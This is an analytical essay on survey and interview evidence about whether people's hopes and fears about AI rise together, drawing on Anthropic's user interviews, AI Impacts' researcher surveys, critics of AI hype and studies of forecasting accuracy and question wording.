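Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, asking about hopes and fears separately. According to its first *Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17, then rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes of 48%, and 64% worried about job losses, but Anthropic warns that the numbers are not comparable. The answers also don't show whose hopes are high, because a person with faint hopes can name three just as an enthusiast can.

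### Hopes and fears in interviews with Claude users

The best evidence against the view that people simply lean towards hope or concern comes from interviews in which they could raise as many hopes and fears as they liked. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what they would want AI to do for them if they had a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against their values. Anthropic then used Claude to classify the answers.

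The company examined five pairs, each a benefit and the harm that competes with it. In each pair, 1.6 to 3.0 times as many people raised both as would be expected if the two were unrelated. The correlation between raising the benefit and raising the harm averaged +0.25 across the five pairs.

The last column of this table gives the highest ratio each pair could have reached. People who raise both sides can't outnumber those who raise the rarer side, so the highest possible ratio is 100% divided by the percentage of people who raise the more common side.

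| Benefit | Raised by | Competing harm | Raised by | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 3.0 |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 2.7 |
| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 6.3 |
| Saving time | 50% | Productivity that proves illusory | 18% | 2.0 |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% | 3.6 |

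The overlap was greatest for emotional support. Of the people interviewed, 16% raised the benefit, 12% raised the harm and 22% raised at least one, so about 6% must have raised both. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have raised both.

Of the people surveyed, 16% valued emotional support, and 10% valued it without mentioning dependence. People who raised one side were much more likely to raise the other, but most raised only one.

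The interview may have produced some of this overlap. Claude asked about a person's vision and then about developments that would go against it, which invites an answer on the same subject. Talkative people will also mention more benefits and more harms. Anthropic replies that such influences should have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the ratios ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. But the highest possible ratio differs greatly between pairs, and the ratio for saving time could not have exceeded 2.0, so unequal ratios are weak evidence that the interview was not responsible.

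The positive correlations also concern one subject at a time. A man who depends on Claude for company at night has thought about the benefits and possible harms of doing so, but he may have no particular hopes or fears about medicine or war. Anthropic concludes that people organise their views around what they value, such as learning or financial security, rather than around optimism or pessimism about AI. This would explain why benefit and harm go together within a subject, even if people who are hopeful about AI overall tend to be less worried about it.

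The same interviews show some sign of such an overall lean. Concern about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall attitude to AI better than any other concern, and regions with more of this concern had more negative attitudes. Of the pairs of benefits and harms, the economic pair also had the weakest link, at +0.16.

The interviews offer even less support for a positive link when people talk about the future. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, cites Anthropic's appendix as showing an average correlation of +0.20 between benefits and harms that people had experienced and +0.07 between those they only anticipated. The lower figure is more relevant to AI researchers' forecasts, because nobody has experienced human extinction or the flourishing that might follow high-level machine intelligence. Only 6.7% of those interviewed raised existential risk.

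Two further findings about AI users seem to conflict. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. But in Anthropic's survey of the American public, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. The 6% of Americans who used it daily both at work and at home worried less than the public about every harm the survey listed, but they were about as likely as other Americans to want the government involved in regulating AI.

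The difference probably comes from who took part. The survey of the public included people who avoid AI because they dislike it, and comparing them with enthusiasts makes the lean towards hope or concern easier to see. Few of them would appear in a sample of Claude users. Among Claude users, someone whose work AI has made much faster has both more to gain from it and more reason to think it could replace her. AI researchers have also chosen to spend their time on the technology, so a lean should be harder to detect among them than among the public.

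## The view that both come from overestimating AI

People who choose to work on AI may be more inclined than most to believe that it will be powerful. If they are wrong, their hopes and concerns could rest on the same mistake. Several critics of the AI industry argue that people who forecast utopia and people who forecast extinction agree on the most important point, that AI will be powerful enough to bring about either. These critics say nobody has given good grounds for believing this.

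These critics can accept the argument from capability, in which hopes and concerns both follow from expecting powerful AI, but they reject that expectation. In their view, a researcher who gives a 20% chance to flourishing and 10% to extinction should lower both figures and give more to the outcomes in between. If optimists and pessimists took the expectation from the same source, their agreement on it is weak evidence that it is true.

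### Where the critics think the premise comes from

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and adds frightening consequences. For example, if a company boasts that its advertising software can change how people vote, a critic who warns that the software will end democracy has accepted the boast, and may even help the company sell the software. In *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, Vice applied the idea to stories about AI firing nuclear weapons or turning everyone into paperclips, and conceded that its own technology site was often fond of such stories.

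According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that critics prefer to study heavily advertised technologies that few people use yet, instead of ones doing harm now. His complaint is about what critics should study. A critic who repeats a company's claim without checking it adds no evidence for it, but the claim may still be true.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the premise to a set of ideas they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share many members and a belief that advanced technology could remake human beings and create a vast, flourishing future population. In their 2024 paper, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue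 that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

Torres says that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it have nearly identical visions of the future. Both expect AGI to lead to utopia if it goes well, but they disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone first. Jaiswal (2025), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the utopia and the apocalypse as two sides of one coin.

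Gebru and Torres also object to AGI for a reason that does not depend on anyone's ideology. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but AGI has no particular job, so nobody can test whether it is safe. They would rather see researchers build systems for defined tasks. Their objection is a reason not to build AGI, but it does not imply that AGI would be weak. A person who believed that companies were about to build something powerful would have more cause for concern if nobody could test it.

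The linguist Emily Bender goes further and denies that "AI" names a single thing. She writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy and his co-authors coined the term for a grant proposal because they needed a label that would cover several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. Marketers still use it for systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, or match photographs of faces. Using one term for all these systems suggests that a single technology can do everything they do.

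Bender's warning applies to anyone who infers from a success with proteins that machines will soon run the economy. It matters less for the survey, because AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence by what the machines can do, so respondents did not need a theory of what "AI" means. General-purpose language models also now do many tasks that once needed separate systems, so the items on a list like hers are more closely related than they used to be.

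### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest argument that the premise is false. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

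Their case for slow effects starts with the stages a new method goes through before it changes society. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, people and firms decide to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them. AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

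AI also faces limits unrelated to safety. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so a system has to learn it on the job, often separately in each firm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many can be run. High test scores are a poor guide to progress through these stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, which language models are good at, and largely leaves out the judgement that legal work requires.

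On danger, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they focus on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping power from it, through audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and the security rule that a program gets access only to what it needs.

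They treat misuse in a similar way. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen purchases of materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the arguments about speed and about control are largely independent. They have found that many readers accept their account of the economy but not their account of safety, a reaction they also discuss in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Such a reader may have modest hopes, at least for the next few decades, but serious concerns. This makes it harder to argue that hope and concern rest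 on a single mistake, because the strongest critics of the premise need one argument to lower people's hopes and another to lower their concerns.

The argument about speed also has less bearing on the AI Impacts figures than one might expect, because the survey question was about AI's overall impact in the long run. A technology that takes fifty years to spread can still lead to flourishing or extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the period they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that gradual effects would not make AI a normal technology. Slow change should mainly reduce the fear of disaster, because it gives people time to notice and correct problems. So a respondent who accepted the argument about speed, and had no view about control, might reasonably lower her figure for "extremely bad" and leave her figure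 for "extremely good" unchanged.

The critics' charge does not fit the typical respondent very well either. On average, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 32% probability to the two extreme outcomes combined and 68% to the three in between. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could say that 32% is still far too high, but most of these researchers did not treat the extremes as the only possibilities.

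The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years, disputed both arguments in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has firm speed limits, and that control is enough if AI systems lack the right aims.

### The missing quadrant

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had put more weight on how fast AI is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They chart the main positions in the debate by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and by how seriously they take bottlenecks,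 meaning the regulations, habits and institutions that hold back a capable system's effects.

| Position | Takes AI's potential seriously | Takes bottlenecks seriously | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological determinism | Yes | No | Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics |
| Defence of the status quo | No | Yes | People who want technology to fit existing professions and rules |
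| The "missing quadrant" | Yes | Yes | Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and, they say, too few others |

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how the positions differ. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A defender of the status quo answers only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask whether they could be faster, for instance if computer simulations replaced some of the testing.

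This chart groups the hopeful executives with the frightened critics, as Gebru and Torres did, but the criticism of them is different. Kapoor and colleagues say that determinists expect AI to overcome every obstacle in society, an objection they can make without claiming that these people expect too much of the technology itself. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation, and they focus on slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

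This view describes some people better than others. As an example, Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years. Yet Amodei also lists limits on what AI can do, including laws and human habits. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how much those limits will slow AI down, which is a difference of degree that a chart with four boxes makes look sharper than it is.

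The authors have also changed their position less than it may seem. They had compared AI with electricity from the start, and in 2025 they wrote that its effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. Their clearest shift is on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide they thought the field was nowhere near it, and added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if it happened. They now take it seriously enough to test for it regularly, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in the first trials. They think even successful self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the AI systems themselves.

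### Who expected too much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted would come within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

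| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
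| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

The mathematics result is the most relevant to hopes and concerns because it involves the same kind of people. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to such a problem. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

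Todd has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and his scoring partly vindicates him. But he also reports that his own numbers were too low, and that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The misses are also less independent than they look in a table. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to return at least part of the way to the older, slower trend. That one misjudgement would make their forecasts too low on many tests.

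Even so, the results refute the claim that expectations of AI were generally inflated, at least for capability and revenue over this period. On the questions that can now be scored, AI researchers as a group underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so overestimating its progress does not explain their hopes and concerns.

We can learn much less about society from these results. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same. The share of work tasks done with AI's help grew faster than forecasters expected, but it is still only 5.7%. This suggests that adoption can be faster than forecast but still slow compared with the improvement in AI itself.

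In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he acknowledged to one of them. So a good record of predicting AI's capabilities does not make someone a good guide to whether it will bring flourishing or extinction, which are social effects on the largest scale.

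Kapoor and colleagues could also object to the choice of measures. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Mathematics and programming tests have easily checked answers. Revenue isn't a test of this kind, and it is harder to dismiss because customers paid for the systems to do real work. But customers may pay a great deal for a tool that is useful without being transformative.

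In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They reasoned that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and could easily be due to chance.

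The prediction has therefore barely held so far. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, the machines should stop improving at about their present level. A clear win for the machines would disprove one of the few concrete claims about what AI cannot do, which was meant to illustrate a more general view that AI has little room to outperform humans.

Todd's scoring does not test the probabilities that researchers gave to extreme outcomes, because those outcomes depend on what happens after machines can do every task, and machines cannot do that yet. Someone who underestimated progress in mathematics may still be overestimating or underestimating the chance of extinction.

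### Motives and truth

The critics often claim both that the premise is false and that people believe it for reasons such as profit, the wish for attention, or ideology. The second claim could be true without the first, and evidence about one does not settle the other. An oil company may have selfish reasons for saying that there is oil under a field, but we would still have to drill to find out whether it is there. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists disputes about the motives and incentives behind claims about AGI alongside disputes about their scientific standing.

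If an executive gains from making AI sound powerful, his claim that it is powerful is weaker evidence, so it makes sense to look for other evidence. In Todd's comparison, the executives' forecasts turned out better than those of people with much less to gain.

Explanations by motive can also be applied to people who doubt that AI will become powerful. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, accuses much of the political left of persuading itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. If he is right, some people dismiss powerful AI because they dislike the companies that build it, but their motive would not make powerful AI any more likely.

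The ideological explanation has other problems. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* suggests that Torres's real objection may be to analytic moral philosophy, since philosophers of many schools discuss the kind of repugnant thought experiment that Torres holds against these movements. Ethan Zuckerman, who also uses the term TESCREAL critically, writes in Prospect that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up are both sincere. He explains that for a longtermist, who gives great weight to people in the distant future, even a small chance that AI will destroy humanity is urgent. But this view concerns how much extinction would matter and gives nobody a reason to think it more likely, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts survey were asked only how likely it is.

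Most of the surveyed researchers also do not seem to be members of these movements. Few were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster held even among those who had thought little about the subject. Bender points out that talk of thinking machines draws on an audience's familiarity with science fiction. Critics could reply that researchers who have barely considered the question may take their 5% from films and headlines. That would make the figure weaker evidence, whether or not it is about right.

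## The view that the answers show uncertainty or question wording

The question about long-run outcomes was the only one that respondents to AI Impacts' survey could not skip, and it names human extinction as an example. A researcher who had never thought about AI causing extinction still had to give a number, and she may have written 5% because 0% seemed too confident. If many people answered this way, the overlap of high hopes and dire concerns would mostly reflect their uncertainty and the design of the survey, and it would be weak evidence of what researchers expect.

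### Two people who give the same answer

Klara has no idea how AI will affect humanity. She has to divide 100% among the form's five boxes, so she puts 20% in each. Leo has studied the subject for years and gives the same answer for different reasons. He thinks there is a 40% chance that machines able to do every task would transform the world, and that a transformation would be as likely to go very well as very badly, so he gives 20% to each extreme. He thinks mildly good, neutral and mildly bad results are equally likely if there is no transformation, so he gives each of those 20% too.

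Klara and Leo both count as having high hopes and dire concerns, but only Leo has reasons for them. Their answers would differ if AI Impacts merged the three middle boxes into one. Klara would divide 100% by three and give each extreme 33%, while Leo would still give each extreme 20%. Their answers would also differ if engineers found a reliable way to control AI. Leo would move most of his 20% from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", while Klara would not know how to change hers.

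In the 2023 results, at most 38% of respondents can have divided the 100% evenly, as Klara did. An even split gives 20% to the extremely bad outcome, and only 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%. More than a third gave zero to at least one of the two extremes.

Respondents could still have started from an even split and adjusted it too little. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a related problem. When experts on cancer of the oesophagus were asked to mark several probabilities on a single line, they seemed to drift towards marks that looked nicely spaced. AI Impacts has used the same five outcomes in every round, so we can't tell from its results how much the number of outcomes affects the answers.

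However, the question's format does not determine the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers that used the same five labels, and its median for the extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. If the label "human extinction" were enough to make people answer 5%, the 2019 median should have been 5% too.

The labels may exaggerate both the hopes and the concerns. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" is a much milder example than human extinction, and a person could expect it without expecting utopia. For the bad outcome, AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents had disasters other than extinction in mind, and that it doesn't know how much of the probability was for literal extinction.

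### Different questions, different dates

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from the survey's questions about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group gave the number of years until the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers describe the same curve of probability over time, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of arrival within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

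Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap was about 70 years in 2023 and more than 60 in both earlier survey rounds that the paper compares.

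Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further off.

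Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities themselves. About 200 of the roughly 2,750 people who answered the timing questions gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. This is impossible, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Grace and colleagues removed these answers.

None of this directly changes the figures on good and bad outcomes, since that question assumes that the machines will exist. But researchers know more about the pace of AI than about how it will affect humanity. If a change in question format can double their estimates of how long the machines will take to arrive, their probabilities of flourishing and extinction are probably no more stable.

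Question wording distorts comparisons between answers less than it distorts the numbers themselves. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the change in expectations was visible even though wording moved the dates a great deal. Similarly, a questionnaire that inflates everyone's concern to a similar degree may still show correctly who is more concerned.

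### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some gave a percentage. Others first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

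This result is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in both answer format and examples. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so the odds format alone would lower their estimates. Another wanted a test that gave rare events as percentages and everyday events, such as the roll of a die, as odds.

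An employee of the institute that ran the study said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected a smaller one among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 10,000, a 5% chance of extinction would become 1 in 200,000.

The low estimates are not necessarily better. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages are awkward for risks below 1%, but it also warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers may think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A person who has just read about lightning may also pick a large number only because the example was large.

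Katja Grace defends the survey mainly by arguing that other changes of wording made little difference. Besides the question about outcomes, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the respondent estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad overall impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
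| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The answers are fairly consistent, with one oddity. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the last question should have drawn lower answers than the second, but its median was twice as high. The shares in the final column differ by only four points, which could be chance. Such a small difference can double the median because many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more.

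Grace's defence rebuts the charge that one loaded phrase produced the 5%, but it doesn't address the problem Karger and colleagues raised, because all four questions asked for percentages. AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving a random part of its next sample the odds format, with and without the examples. Asking for the chance of flourishing in odds would also be useful, because comparisons with lightning might lower estimates of extinction much more than estimates of flourishing, which would remove much of the overlap.

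### What people mean by 5%

A commenter on AI Impacts' January 2024 announcement guessed that many people had written 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He took the median as an upper limit on what researchers really believe. Officials also interpret such numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

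In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace replies to a stronger version of the guess, that 5% stands for something like one in a million. Someone who had such a tiny figure in mind and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers as high as 10% or 50%, and if 5% really means less than 1%, those answers would need reinterpreting too. It would be strange if many researchers sincerely believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was about 5%.

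She adds that if people lowered their estimates after considering other rare events, those who had thought most about AI's effects should give the lowest figures. But on the extinction questions, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the matter and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This argument is weaker than the others, because people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about AI's effects.

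Together, these replies make it unlikely that the typical 5% represents a minuscule risk. But Grace concedes in a footnote that many of the 0% and 1% answers might represent tiny fractions of a percent. As she says, this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It does weaken the finding that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, because that count includes answers of 1%. The figures with a 5% threshold are more reliable.

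Her replies are also less effective against the view that 5% means "don't know" than against the view that it means "almost impossible". Someone without an opinion may write 5% because it is small, round and not zero. The survey counted people as having thought little about the subject if it had come up in conversation a few times or if they could not remember thinking about it at all. This group's median of 5% is evidence that committed worriers did not produce the overall result, but we would also expect that median if 5% were a default answer. Another commenter on the 2024 announcement, who defended the survey against other criticisms, thought this lack of reflection complicated the results far more than the response rate did.

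The high completion rate isn't evidence of real opinions either, because respondents without one still had to fill in the boxes. A "don't know" option, or a question about how confident respondents were in their numbers, would help show how many had no real opinion. Few of the Claude users in Anthropic's interviews mentioned existential risk unprompted. They are a different population, but the contrast suggests that many people who estimate the probability of extinction when asked would not have raised the subject themselves.

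### Who answers, and who becomes a researcher

A critic commenting on AI Impacts' announcement thought a response rate of 15% was too low to support any conclusion about AI researchers in general. The critic pointed out that several medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below about 60%. The commenter who defended the survey replied that worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the others for the true share who give extinction at least a 10% chance to be 20% instead of 40%. Response rates differed by a factor of at most about 1.5 between groups such as junior and senior authors.

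The same method works for the overlap. If people who gave some probability to both extremes were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the 64% in the sample would correspond to 54% of all the researchers invited. If they were twice as likely, it would be 47%, and if they were three times as likely, 37%. With a moderate bias, the overlap would therefore still be common, though perhaps no longer found in a majority of researchers.

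A strong bias seems unlikely, because the invitation didn't mention risk. The *FAQ* adds that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that extinction first appears on the third page. Low response did leave people working in industry underrepresented. Grace and colleagues found that they were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the median answer on extinction was the same for industry and academic researchers.

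Selection can also occur when people choose their field, and a response rate of 100% would not remove it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that belief in AI's power draws people into the field, where their colleagues reinforce it. If they are right, AI researchers will have both higher hopes and graver concerns than equally informed people who chose other work. Grace's replies are about who took the survey, so they don't answer this objection.

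### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that nobody has a sound basis for any probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

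We can't identify the best forecasters from their past success either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Ordinary scoring penalizes such errors so lightly that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, or about a trillion with another common scoring rule.

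Outcomes so far have not shown whether superforecasters or subject experts are better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, although they had given very different estimates of the risk of extinction.

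Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions. They also maintain that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, but a reader objected beneath their essay that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. In the essay, they argue that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers first. This puts the burden of proof on supporters of restrictions, but people who fear an irreversible disaster may reasonably put it on opponents.

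Grace agrees that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. But she argues in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that governments have to act on guesses anyway, because whether to hurry or regulate a technology depends on what people expect from it. She also thinks the survey disproved the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

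She is right about that belief. A survey can measure the danger poorly and still accurately record what researchers think, just as a poll of football fans can show whom they expect to win without predicting the result. The overlap of hopes and concerns is a fact about opinion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not refute it. Answers like Klara's are a greater problem for the finding, because they do not reflect an opinion.

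### Answering habits can imitate a correlation

How people fill in forms also affects whether hopes and concerns appear to rise together. Suppose Mia and Noah both think extremely good and extremely bad outcomes each have about a 2% chance. Mia dislikes leaving a box empty and rounds both up to 5%, while Noah rounds both down to 0%. In the data, Mia appears both more hopeful and more concerned than Noah, although they agree.

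If many respondents differ in whether they avoid zeros, the survey will show a more positive correlation between hope and concern than their beliefs justify. Requiring answers to total 100% makes the correlation more negative. AI Impacts' separate extinction questions can help with this second problem, since respondents can answer them without taking probability away from flourishing. They can't remove the effect of avoiding zeros, because someone who avoids them on one question will probably do so on the next.

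## Whether researchers' hopes and concerns are correlated

Grace and colleagues do not report a correlation between the probabilities researchers gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The figures they report are consistent with a positive correlation, a negative one or none. Differences between groups of researchers suggest that hope and concern rise together and changes between survey years are mixed, but both kinds of evidence are weak.

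### What the published percentages allow

The gap in concern between net optimists (48%) and everyone else (about 78%) is poor evidence that hopeful people worry less. People who give bad outcomes a lower probability are more likely to count as net optimists, and this alone creates some of the gap. Suppose every respondent gave good outcomes a total probability of 40%, but half gave bad outcomes 20% and the other half 50%. The first half would be net optimists and the second half net pessimists. Concern would be more common among the pessimists, even though everyone was equally hopeful.

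The share of researchers who gave at least 5% to both extremes could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. It can't exceed 58%, because only 58% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. The median for the extremely good outcome was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave it 10% or more, and that half must overlap with the 58% by at least 8% of the sample.

The finding that 64% gave some probability to both extremes is also hard to interpret without knowing what share gave some probability to each extreme separately. If 80% gave some to the good extreme, 80% gave some to the bad one, and the two were unrelated, 64% would give some to both (80% of 80%). Grace and colleagues publish only the joint figure, so the table shows what 64% would mean for several possible shares.

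| Gave some probability to each extreme | Expected to give some to both if unrelated | What a joint figure of 64% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 41% | The same people gave weight to both |
| 70% | 49% | A strong positive link |
| 80% | 64% | No link |
| 82% | 67% | A weak negative link |

The shares can't both be higher than 82%, because more than 100% of the sample would then have given weight to at least one extreme. The link could therefore be strongly positive but at most mildly negative. However, it depends only on whether people wrote zero or a higher number. Avoiding zeros, as in the example of Mia and Noah, could therefore produce a positive link, and a researcher who raised their estimate for extinction from 1% to 40% would not change it.

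### Why zero is not the neutral point

Because each respondent's answers have to total 100%, a correlation of zero doesn't mean that hope and concern are unrelated. If the survey had offered only two outcomes, every point added to one would have come from the other, so the correlation would have been −1 whatever people thought. With five outcomes, the fixed total still tends to make the correlation negative, but less strongly, because a respondent who raises her figure for flourishing can take the points from any of the other four.

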